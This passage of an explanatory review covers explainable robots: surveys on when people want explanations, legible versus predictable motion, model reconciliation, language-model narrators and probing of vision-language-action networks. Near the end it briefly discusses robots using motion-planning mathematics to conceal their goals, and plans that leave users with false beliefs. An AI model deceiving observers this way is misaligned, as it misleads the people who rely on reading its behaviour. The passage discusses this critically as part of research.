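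The method works less well for the mug. Suppose the robot scans the counter and then sets off for the living room, although the user expected it to pick up the mug. The program would correctly flag this as a surprise. The new plan depends on the robot having found no green mug, so the robot would say "I haven't found a green mug here, so I'm going to look in the living room." This is true but doesn't mention the blue mug, because the plan didn't depend on there being one. To find the useful fact, the program would have to start from the plan the user expected and check which of its conditions failed. Here only the colour condition fails, because there is a mug on the counter. Miller notes that researchers have studied "Why didn't you...?" questions for BDI programs, but that most work on such questions doesn't isolate the difference between the two cases.

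The rule against repetition causes another problem. Once the robot has explained why it left the counter without a mug, it will say nothing the next time, even if the cause is now glare instead of a wrong colour, because the sets record which actions follow each other but not why. Wang and colleagues have built only a simulated prototype, so nobody knows yet how often this would matter to people living with such a robot.

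### When people want an explanation

Wang and colleagues based the design on an online survey of 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members. Participants saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read descriptions of three to six household tasks, each with an action likely to seem odd. For each task, they rated how surprised they were, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations from 1 to 5.

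| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances plus a redundant next action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the specific action | 1.53 |

Surprise was a good predictor of whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). For example, a person with an even chance of wanting an explanation would have about a 77 per cent chance if they were one point more surprised. The analysis used 120 answers, several from each participant, so the interval is probably too narrow.

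Participants had just read what the task was, so they learned nothing new from being told the overall goal. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against explanations in terms of desires. In the green mug case, the user also already knew the goal, having supplied it. Long accounts of the robot's beliefs did fairly well, which suggests that people will put up with extra detail if the account includes the fact they need.

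The survey can't show which explanations help people understand a robot, because participants rated written sentences about an imaginary robot and didn't have to predict or fix anything.

### Choosing what to say

An experiment with a team of talking robots shows why ratings may mislead. Singh, Baranwal and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden describe it in *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (2020). They wanted robots to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more.

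Their three humanoid robots moved objects between numbered squares on a table and announced their plan in stages. An algorithm covers the plan with as few groups of consecutive moves as possible. Each group has at most four moves, all involving the same robot or the same object. For example, if robots A and B move a toy duck in two steps, and C and A then move a cup in three, the robots would make one announcement about the duck and one about the cup.

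The researchers compared the algorithm's groups of moves with random groups and with announcing every move separately. They showed 25 people a video of each version. After the first video, participants wrote down what the robots had done, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.61 for the algorithm's groups, only slightly above the 0.58 for separate announcements, and 0.29 for random groups. Only eight or nine people saw each version first, so these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

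People's preferences, by contrast, differed clearly (p = 0.001), and they liked the random version best. Two participants commented that it was the only one in which the robots really seemed to interact. So people may enjoy an explanation that leaves them with a poor memory of what happened. The experiment tested only part of Grice's maxim. It compared ways of grouping information, but the robots always named every robot, object and square involved, so it did not test what a robot could safely leave out.

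Persiani and Hellström take up that question with the distance between the robot's model and its estimate of the user's model. They choose the statement that reduces this distance most, which comes to

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o}\left[\log P_R^H(o \mid \pi_R) - \log \mathbb{E}\left[P_R^H(o \mid \pi)\right]\right]$$

Here $o$ is a statement about one or more planned actions. The first term is high if the statement fits the robot's actual plan, $\pi_R$. The second term counts against the statement and is high if the statement also fits the other plans $\pi$ that the user considers possible. A false statement about the plan scores minus infinity, so the method never selects one.

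Suppose the user thinks the robot is equally likely to search the living room, the bedroom or the study, or to go and recharge. "I will leave the kitchen" fits all four plans and gives the user no information. If only two of the plans involve turning left in the hall, "I will turn left in the hall" gives one bit. "I will search the living-room shelf" fits just one plan and gives two bits, so the robot should say that first.

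Persiani and Hellström tested the method with ten people who played warehouse operators meeting an unfamiliar robot. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read statements about its plan one by one, and after each they chose the robot's goal from three options or said they didn't know. When the most informative statements came first, participants were right 85 per cent of the time after about a fifth of the plan, or roughly two statements. They needed about half the plan to do as well when it was told backwards, and nearly all of it when it was told in order. In one scenario, the account told in order began with the robot driving to the central corridor, while the informative one began with the red circle it was going to pick up.

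This method tends to state the goal early, although people in the kitchen survey saw little use in hearing only the goal. They already knew the goal, whereas the warehouse operators didn't, so the two results are compatible. A robot should choose what to say based on what its listener already knows. That knowledge was easy to estimate in the warehouse test because everyone received a thorough introduction and there were only three possible goals. A related approach, model reconciliation, uses explanations to correct whatever mistaken assumption makes the robot's plan look wrong.

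### Language models as narrators

The Umeå robots filled in sentence templates, so they could answer only questions that their designers had foreseen. A language model can handle much freer conversation, but its answers may be made up. In *From Woofs to Words*, Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) divide the work between a language model and a planner in a four-legged guide robot built at Binghamton University in New York State.

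If a blind user says "I'm thirsty", the language model matches the request to places on a fixed list, such as the kitchen and the water fountain. A symbolic planner, which reasons with explicit rules about rooms and doors, then works out a route to each place, its travel time and the number of doors on the way. The language model puts these facts into a sentence, for example that the kitchen is about three minutes away through one door and the fountain is a minute away with no doors. Once the user chooses, the robot sets off and describes the surroundings when it enters a new area or after a long silence.

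A safeguard replaces the language model's reply with a stock sentence if it has the wrong format or suggests no valid location. The safeguard wouldn't catch a reply that named the right room but gave the wrong number of doors, but engineers can compare such a reply with the planner's output. They couldn't do this if the language model had generated the route as well. The planner relies on a map that Hayamizu and colleagues assume to be complete, so a newly locked door would lead to a fluent but false description.

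They recruited seven legally blind people to walk with the robot to a conference room, and later excluded one who didn't meet the vision requirement. Each participant tried three versions of the robot. One talked only before setting off, another also described the surroundings on the way, and the full version added details of the planned route. Participants rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5.

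| Statement | Talk before setting off only | Surroundings | Surroundings and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot is helpful compared with no tools | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| The robot is helpful compared with other tools | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| It can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I can easily communicate with it | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
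| I would prefer a guide dog | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

The full version scored highest, or joint highest, on usefulness, helpfulness and ease of communication. But with six people, if one person changes one answer by one point, the average moves by 0.17, as much as the gap in usefulness between the two more talkative versions. Hayamizu and colleagues interpret the last row as a preference for the robot over a real dog. As they print the question, however, a higher score means a preference for the dog, so the full version did worst. Only two of the seven recruits had ever had a guide dog.

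For safety, an expert operator controlled all the robot's movements remotely. Hayamizu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their evaluation of the dialogue, which is fair if the aim is to find out whether people like hearing about routes and rooms. But the robot was describing a planner's route while a person steered it, so the study can't show whether the explanations would help someone understand an autonomous robot, particularly one that stopped or turned unexpectedly. The questionnaire also didn't test whether participants knew where they were or what the robot would do next.

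A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate the blind user. The system identified the right destination in 94.8 per cent of 77 conversations. In three further tasks with several suitable destinations, descriptions of the routes led the simulated user to pick the closest one. The conversations were about 12 seconds longer, but the estimated total time fell from 277 to 230 seconds. A real user might have other priorities, such as avoiding doors.

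A robot without a planner has no such list of facts, so a language model would have to supply the reasons too, and those might not be the robot's actual reasons. Miller accepts some inaccuracy in explanations even from carefully designed systems, and proposes that these systems keep a simpler model of their own decisions just for giving explanations.

### Does talk of beliefs mislead people?

A robot that says "I believe the mug is blue" may lead its user to assume that it also understands why the user wants the mug, or that it would notice if someone were teasing it. Thellman and de Graaf found that some people do make similar assumptions. They showed 155 people a video in which a person distracts a humanoid robot and moves a ball from under one cup to another. Of these, 19 per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although current robots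 arguably don't represent people's intentions in this way. This assumption also seemed to affect how people treated the robot, since those who made it were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

The experiment shows that people credit robots with too much, but it doesn't show that explanations cause this, because it didn't compare a robot that talks about beliefs with one that describes its sensors and software. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) shows that people also expect different explanations depending on how human the robot looks, so wording is only one possible source of the problem.

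Defenders of belief talk reply that people will attribute thoughts to robots anyway, so designers should help them attribute the right ones. A robot that says "I have the mug listed as blue" at least gives the user a correct idea of what it represents. Defenders can also appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it can be useful to treat a machine as if it had beliefs and desires. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that doing so doesn't commit anyone to thinking that the beliefs really exist. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary users make this distinction, and Datteri notes that few studies have asked people whether they think robots really have minds.

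Whether robots have reasons at all is also open to philosophical doubt. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis distinguishes a reason why something happened from a reason for which someone acted. Oversleeping can explain why a person missed a lecture, but it isn't a consideration the person acted on. Similarly, the yellow lamp explains why the robot reported no green mug, but the robot didn't act for that reason. The label "blue" is a better candidate for such a reason, because the program used it to choose a plan. That may be enough for the user, since the label explains the robot's behaviour whether or not it counts as a belief in the full human sense.

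In *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) propose that robots should state clearly whether they are describing a reason or a cause, such as an internal fault. This would help when the robot can tell which it is. When the lamp makes the colour detector give a wrong reading, the robot can't tell, and it will give its reason with no sign that anything is wrong.

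Papagni and Koeszegi think no explanation can be perfectly accurate, and they care more about whether the listener finds it plausible. They recognise the danger that listeners may not notice when a plausible explanation rests on a false premise. In one of their experiments, people used a virtual learning assistant seven times. After it gave a wrong recommendation, their trust recovered faster if the assistant offered an explanation, even though they didn't always open it. The offer alone seems to have reassured them.

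To guard against this, they want people to be able to question an explanation and ask for more detail. A user who hears that there is no green mug could then ask which mugs the robot did find and learn about the blue one.

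## The case for behaviour that fits what people expect

Someone carrying a hot pan past a robot can't stop to read its screen or wait for it to finish a sentence. Some researchers therefore want the robot's movements and choices to make its intentions clear. Mazzola and colleagues argue that people who immediately understand a robot's actions can keep their attention on their own task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about planning for machines that work with people, takes as its ideal long-standing collaborators, who can work together without words because each has learned what to expect of the other.

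### Predictable and legible movement

Suppose two cups stand close together on a counter and a robot arm reaches for the left one. A person who already knows the target will expect a straight reach. A person who doesn't know it learns little from a straight reach, because for most of the way the hand could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings out to the left first, the second person can identify the target early, but the first may wonder why the arm is taking a detour.

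Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the straight reach predictable and the swinging one legible. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects once they know the goal. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion is also legible. That is true when only one goal could explain the movement, but when two goals lie in nearly the same direction, the robot may have to give up some predictability to be legible, or the reverse. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write clearly for other readers but scrawl in their diaries, so a friend who opened a diary would expect the scrawl even though it is hard to read.

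### How an observer infers the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function $C$ defines what efficient means, for example a short path, and the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. Someone who sees only part of a movement has to reason backwards from the path to the goal, which Dragan and Srinivasa model with Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

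Here $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path from the start $S$ to the hand's current position $Q$. $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to the goal $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest cost of getting there from $S$. $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula compares the cost of reaching a goal via the path so far with the cost of the best path from the start. A goal becomes less probable the further out of its way the hand would have gone to reach it.

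In the case of the two cups, suppose both cost the same to reach from the start and the observer has no reason to favour either. The cost of the path so far is also the same whichever cup is the goal, so only the remaining costs matter. If the hand now has a remaining cost of 1 to the left cup and 2 to the right, then

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.73$$

Suppose the arm swings out instead, and the remaining costs at the same moment are 1.2 and 2.6. The hand is now further from the left cup, but so much further from the other that the probability of the left cup rises to about 0.80. Animators exaggerate movements for the same reason. Dragan and Srinivasa's software produced the exaggeration by searching for paths that make the right goal more probable, without being programmed to exaggerate. When the robot is reaching for the middle of three goals in a row, the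 straight path is also the most legible, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal.

To compare whole paths, they average the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the movement and give early moments more weight:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

One choice for the weight is $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement. As a rough example, suppose three moments have weights 3, 2 and 1. A straight reach that gives the left cup probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.60. A curved reach with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.77, although both end at 0.9.

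### What people could tell from the movement

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched slowed-down videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored higher the earlier they answered correctly, and zero if they were wrong.

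On average, people rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. The legible path led to better guesses, with a mean score of 6.75 compared with 5.73 for the predictable path. Random guessing would score 2.5. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 and p = 0.019), but both are small, with the choice of path accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation in either measure.

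The results for HERB didn't fit the theory, because people found its legible path at least as close to their expectations as its predictable one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formula may describe how people reason, but using it also requires knowing what each person considers efficient, and people disagree about that when the machine is unfamiliar.

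Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. According to the formula, swinging further out can keep making the goal clearer, however odd the path becomes. Dragan and Srinivasa capped how inefficient the dot's path could be and tested different caps with 297 people. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those shown the path with a cap of 320 were less sure of the goal than those shown the path with a cap of 40, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object. The formula leaves out that possibility because it assumes the observer is considering a fixed list of goals.

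The cap, which Dragan and Srinivasa call a trust region, is a sensible remedy, and within it the effect was much larger than in the first experiment (about 20 per cent of the variation). But the experiment used a dot with two possible goals. Someone would have to find the limit for a real arm in a crowded kitchen, and Dragan and Srinivasa list this among the open problems. There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile outside videos. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people worked with a robot on a physical task, and that the work felt more fluent.

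### Choosing which intention to reveal

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side to pass on, and seldom cares where the robot is going. A robot that drives straight down the middle makes its destination clear but not its passing side. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested which of the two a robot's movement should reveal. Their 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. People moved more smoothly when the robot's path showed its passing side instead of its destination, particularly when the robot could change sides in response to them. They also rated this robot as more competent and less tiring to deal with.

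In a second study, also with 45 people, Goyal and colleagues distracted the participants. Legible motion still helped people move smoothly, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. The mathematics can allow for inattention by dividing every cost by a number $\lambda$, which is larger for a more distracted observer. With the two cups, $\lambda = 4$ lowers the probability of the left cup from 0.73 to 0.56, so a distracted person learns almost nothing from the same reach. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability approaches 0.5.

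Movement can also reveal what a robot has inferred about the user. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick while software guesses what they are reaching for and helps. If the user wants a tissue that stands near a cup, efficient help towards the tissue looks the same as help towards the cup. The user therefore keeps steering even when the guess is right, and is slow to notice when it is wrong.

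The software rates each possible arm movement by how typical it would be of someone reaching for the tissue rather than the most likely alternative, and balances this rating against progress. The arm takes more control only when the software is fairly confident and the hand is close to the object, so the strength of its help indicates its confidence. In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's guess better than with ordinary assistance and put less effort into steering. The movement exposes a mistaken guess while the user can still correct it easily, which is a stronger argument for legible motion than smoother reaching.

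### From movements to plans

Legible movement shows where a robot is going next but not why its overall plan is a good one, so a person may follow every turn and still think the route is foolish. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, trace this to a difference between two models. The robot's model, $\mathcal{M}^R$, contains the state of the world as the robot represents it, its goal, and the actions it can take, with their costs, conditions and effects. The second model, $\mathcal{M}^R_h$, is the one the person attributes to the robot. A plan that is optimal in the robot's model may look wrong to the person because it is suboptimal in the model they attribute to it.

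There are two ways to close the gap. In explicable planning, the robot chooses a plan it can carry out that costs close to the minimum in the person's model, even if this costs more in its own. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own best plan and corrects the person's model until that plan looks best there too. The aim is to find the smallest set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ for which

$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h + \mathcal{E}}$$

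where $\pi^*$ is the robot's best plan and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model.

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel across an office building, and its user has an old map.

| Route | Cost on the user's map | Cost on the robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 10 (boxes in the way) |
| Through the offices | 7 | 7 |
| Outside | 12 | Impossible (locked gate) |

The user expects the robot to take the corridor. The robot can conform by squeezing past the boxes, at a cost of 10, or it can go through the offices at a cost of 7 and tell the user about the boxes. Once the user's map includes the boxes, the offices are the best route on that map too. The user also doesn't know about the locked gate, but the robot doesn't have to mention it. If the boxes blocked the corridor completely, the robot couldn't conform and would have to explain.

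The useful fact is about the route the robot didn't take. Correcting only the user's beliefs about the chosen route wouldn't help, because the user was already right about the offices. Programs that explain a robot's action by the conditions behind its plan tend to miss such facts, which is why the robot in the mug example never mentioned the blue mug.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot weigh the two options while it plans. It minimises

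$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left| C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) - C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R} \right|$$

which is the number of corrections plus $\alpha$ times the extra cost of the plan to the robot. In the example, explaining costs 1 and conforming costs $3\alpha$, so the robot squeezes past the boxes only if $\alpha$ is below a third. A low value might suit a robot in a collapsed building with a poor radio link, for which every message is expensive. The robot can also do some of each. After a software update that gives it new manoeuvres, it might explain a few and keep to its old habits for the rest, so as not to alarm its user.

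A short explanation can stop working when the user learns more about the robot's map. Suppose the map also includes a new ramp that would cut the outside route to 6 if the gate were open. If the robot later mentions the ramp, choosing the offices will look like a mistake again, because the user still hasn't heard about the gate. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer explanation that no further correction can undo, which here would include both the boxes and the gate.

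Their example shows that a minimal correction can also leave out facts about how the robot works. A wheeled robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the single correction "moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to make the robot's plan look optimal. The user still doesn't know that the torso has to be down. That is harmless for someone who only watches the robot carry out this plan, but it could matter to someone who has to drive it.

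### Testing model reconciliation on people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study with the same main title as the earlier paper, reported the first experiments with people. The experiments used maps of a disaster site where rubble blocked some paths. In one, 22 students played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to justify a route. Students with no limit on how much they could mark mostly marked every difference. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced the smallest complete explanation, as the algorithm does. So people can explain this way, but they don't seem to unless they have to be brief.

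In the other experiment, 27 people played the robot's commander. They saw a route for each of 12 maps and judged whether it was the best one. They gained 50 points for each correct answer, and lost 20 for each wrong one and 5 for each request for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation nearly always judged the route correctly.

The robot's plans were less efficient when they conformed to what people expected. Its best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. A compromise plan had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Fully explicable plans needed none, but their cost was 16, nearly three times that of the best plans. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was the best possible on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people being imperfect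 planners. The second reason is a problem for the theory, which counts a plan as understandable if it is optimal in the person's model. Someone who can't find the optimal route at a glance may not recognise it when the robot takes it.

The theory also treats all corrections as equally useful. The same plan may have several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people value some of them more than others. A user might rather hear about the boxes, which someone can move, than about an equally valid fact that nobody can change.

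### When the robot may be the one that is wrong

In all this work, the robot corrects the person's model to match its own, never the reverse. That makes sense if the robot is inside the building and the person has an old map. It would make no sense in the mug story, where only the person can see that the mug is green.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the robot and its user can correct each other's picture of the situation. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm built at the German Aerospace Center for people with severe motor impairments. In the main example, a user asks why the robot can't grasp a greenish cup.

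The robot has a database of the kinds of object it can recognise, a list of what it currently detects, and a record of which actions are possible and what blocks the others. A language model takes the object and the action from the user's question and searches these in turn. The search has five possible outcomes. The kind of object may be missing from the database, or it may be in the database but not currently detected. The robot may never have learned the action, or something may be blocking it, as when the robot must pick up a thermos before it can pour. Or the robot may be able to do what the user wants, in which case there is no disagreement. The method doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs, because the question usually reveals the relevant belief.

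The user can then disagree. If the robot reports that it can't open the microwave because it is open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the record. If the user insists that a missing object is there, the software uses the same language model, which can also interpret images, to look for it in the camera picture, and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the software adds the object to the record anyway, and the user steers the hand towards it to show where it is. Users can correct only the robot's picture of the current scene. Teaching it a new kind of object or action usually takes an expert.

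Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 scenes with prepared questions, running each three times in a simulation of the robot. It explained missing objects correctly every time. It correctly identified what was blocking an action 78.79 per cent of the time, and its suggestions for finding an object were right 78.12 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes about blocked actions came from the names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, Bagganas, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.42 per cent. A model given the picture and the question but none of the robot's records did considerably worse, so the explanations depend on those records as well as common sense.

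These figures measure whether the answers were right, as judged by one of the researchers and a language model. Nobody has yet tested whether the answers help users, and the experimenters operated the real robot themselves in the demonstrations. The system also lets the user overrule the robot, which is right for the green mug but risky if the user is mistaken, for example about whether an oven is off. Asked about the green mug, the robot would presumably say that it can't see one, without mentioning the blue mug. If the user then adds the green mug by hand, the robot's list could contain two mugs where there is only one.

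### Estimating what people expect

The founding work on model reconciliation assumes that the robot has a copy of the model a person ascribes to it, but the robot would usually have to learn that model. In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), people marked each action in a plan as expected or not, and a statistical model learned to predict their scores from the distance between the plan and the one they would have expected. *SLOT-V* (2022) similarly learns the observer's model for arm movements, which researchers had mostly written by hand. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) accounts for people revising their expectations as they watch.

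Learning people's expectations helps if they broadly agree. The five people asked about HERB did not, and a model trained on all of them might suit none. Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest letting people get used to how a robot moves. Their early results were encouraging for natural-looking motion but much less so for other motion. The approach by Besch and colleagues seems more promising where there is time to talk, because the robot waits for a question instead of guessing what the person believes. In a corridor there is no time to talk, but the robot only has to estimate a few things, such as which side the pedestrian expects it to take.

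### What familiar behaviour can hide

The most serious objection is that a robot can match people's expectations while its picture of the situation differs from theirs. Suppose the delivery robot squeezes past the boxes because its user expects it to take the corridor. The user predicted the route correctly and sees the parcel arrive. They therefore have good reason to think the corridor is clear, and may send a colleague down it with a trolley.

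The formula from Chakraborti and colleagues lets the robot explain itself when the plan people expect is too much worse for the robot than its best one, so they can reply that explicable planning was never meant to stand alone. But the formula weighs only how much worse the expected plan is for the robot and how long the explanation would be. It has no penalty for leaving the user with a false belief, so it will favour silence even when the boxes matter far more to the user than to the robot. A designer could add such a penalty, but the robot would then need to estimate what the user will do with the belief.

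Legible motion is less open to this objection, because it departs from what people expect in order to inform them. But a robot can use the same mathematics to conceal its goal, by choosing the path that makes the true goal seem less probable. Dragan's thesis extends the method to deception, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses it to plan motion that is either legible or illegible, taking several observers into account. This has honest uses, such as keeping a delivery private from passers-by, but an observer who finds a movement easy to read can't conclude from that alone that the reading is right. Spoken explanations carry a similar danger, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* advises against training a system simply to produce explanations that please its users.

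Even a movement that doesn't mislead the user conveys only part of the robot's picture of its situation. When the home robot turns away from the counter and heads for the living room, the user can tell early from a legible turn where it is going, but not that it has labelled the green mug blue. Legible motion also requires a goal and a cost function that the planning software can use, and model reconciliation requires a list of facts and actions to compare with the user's. A robot that runs on a neural network may have none of these.

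## The case for reading the robot's neural network directly

Displays, spoken reasons and familiar plans all rely on a store of detections, goals and plans that other software can read. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy has no such store. To make such a policy, engineers usually start with a network that already relates pictures to text and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations of robot tasks. The network takes in camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a few movements at a time.

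In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) see no principled way to find out why a vision-language-action (VLA) policy failed other than watching it. Some researchers therefore look for the reasons in the network's internal activity, using tools first developed for language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) describe their framework as the first of this kind for VLA policies. This approach is appealing because the network computes the robot's movements from its internal activity, but that activity is difficult to interpret.

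### What there is to read

A VLA policy splits each camera image into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. Each piece is called a token, and every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. π0.5, a policy that appears in most of this research, handles 768 image tokens at each time step. Each activation in its main network has 2,048 numbers, so each layer produces about 1.6 million numbers for the images alone. π0.5 also has a second, smaller network, the action expert, which turns the result into movement. OpenVLA, another common test case, has no separate action expert.

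A single number in an activation rarely stands for anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers by spreading each quantity over many numbers, so that each number helps represent many quantities. Researchers who study language models can at least check which words a pattern of activity makes more likely. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, point out that a robot's outputs are movements, which have no inherent meaning. To find out what a change inside the network does, researchers often have to let the robot attempt the whole task.

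### Decoding a fact with a probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a policy represents the bowl as grasped. They record activations at many moments, label each moment "grasped" or "not grasped" from the simulator, and fit a formula that turns an activation $z$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{grasped}) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the formula also works on new runs, the fact is linearly decodable.

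Probes are often very good at detecting whether a fact about the robot's situation is true. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to π0.5 on a real robot arm that puts a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false. The median AUROC in the main network was 0.998, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

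They then repeated the test on an untrained copy of π0.5, and the probes still reached 0.87. The copy had learned nothing about pots or lids, but the probes could extract the answer from the camera image and joint readings it received. In the untrained action expert, the score fell to chance. A probe's success may therefore depend more on a network's inputs than on what the network has learned to represent.

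A probe can also score well by using a shortcut. If the robot usually grasps the bowl about five seconds in, a probe that only detects elapsed time will seem to detect grasping. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) guards against this by comparing moments from the same task at the same elapsed time.

Even a fact that the network represents may not influence what the robot does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that probes on π0.5 and another policy, GR00T N1.7, identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, but the robots did not reliably choose that object. Grant and colleagues found a similar pattern in five VLA policies. Probes identified the kind of instruction each policy had received with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet the instruction often made little difference when the scene alone suggested what to do. When they told π0.5 not to do a task,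 it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts, although anyone relying on the probe would have concluded that the robot had understood the instruction.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that robots tend to succeed more often on an instruction when probes decode its target more accurately, but it notes that this correlation might not be causal. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that information can be present in a form that a linear formula can't extract.

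Probes are also an unreliable way to find a robot's mistakes, because researchers fit them to labels that describe the world, not the robot's picture of it. If a probe for mug colour gives "blue" for a green mug, the policy may have misrepresented the colour, or the probe may have misread a correct representation. With an explicit object list, a person could check which colour the robot had recorded.

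### Splitting activity into features

A probe answers only the question that someone thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and produces a whole dictionary of candidate features, which researchers can then try to name. It has two parts, which Ahmed and colleagues write as

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

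The encoder, on the left, turns an activation $x$ into one number per feature, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation as a sum of fixed directions $u_i$, each multiplied by its feature's strength $\alpha_i$ (the encoder's number times a fixed scale). Training makes the following as small as possible:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

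The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero.

Sparsity helps training find features that people can name. For example, if the two-number activation (1.2, 1.6) appears whenever the gripper is about to close, the decoder could rebuild it exactly in two ways. It could use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 2. Training favours the single direction because its total strength is 2 rather than 2.8. The result is one feature for the whole pattern, which is a good candidate for the name "gripper about to close".

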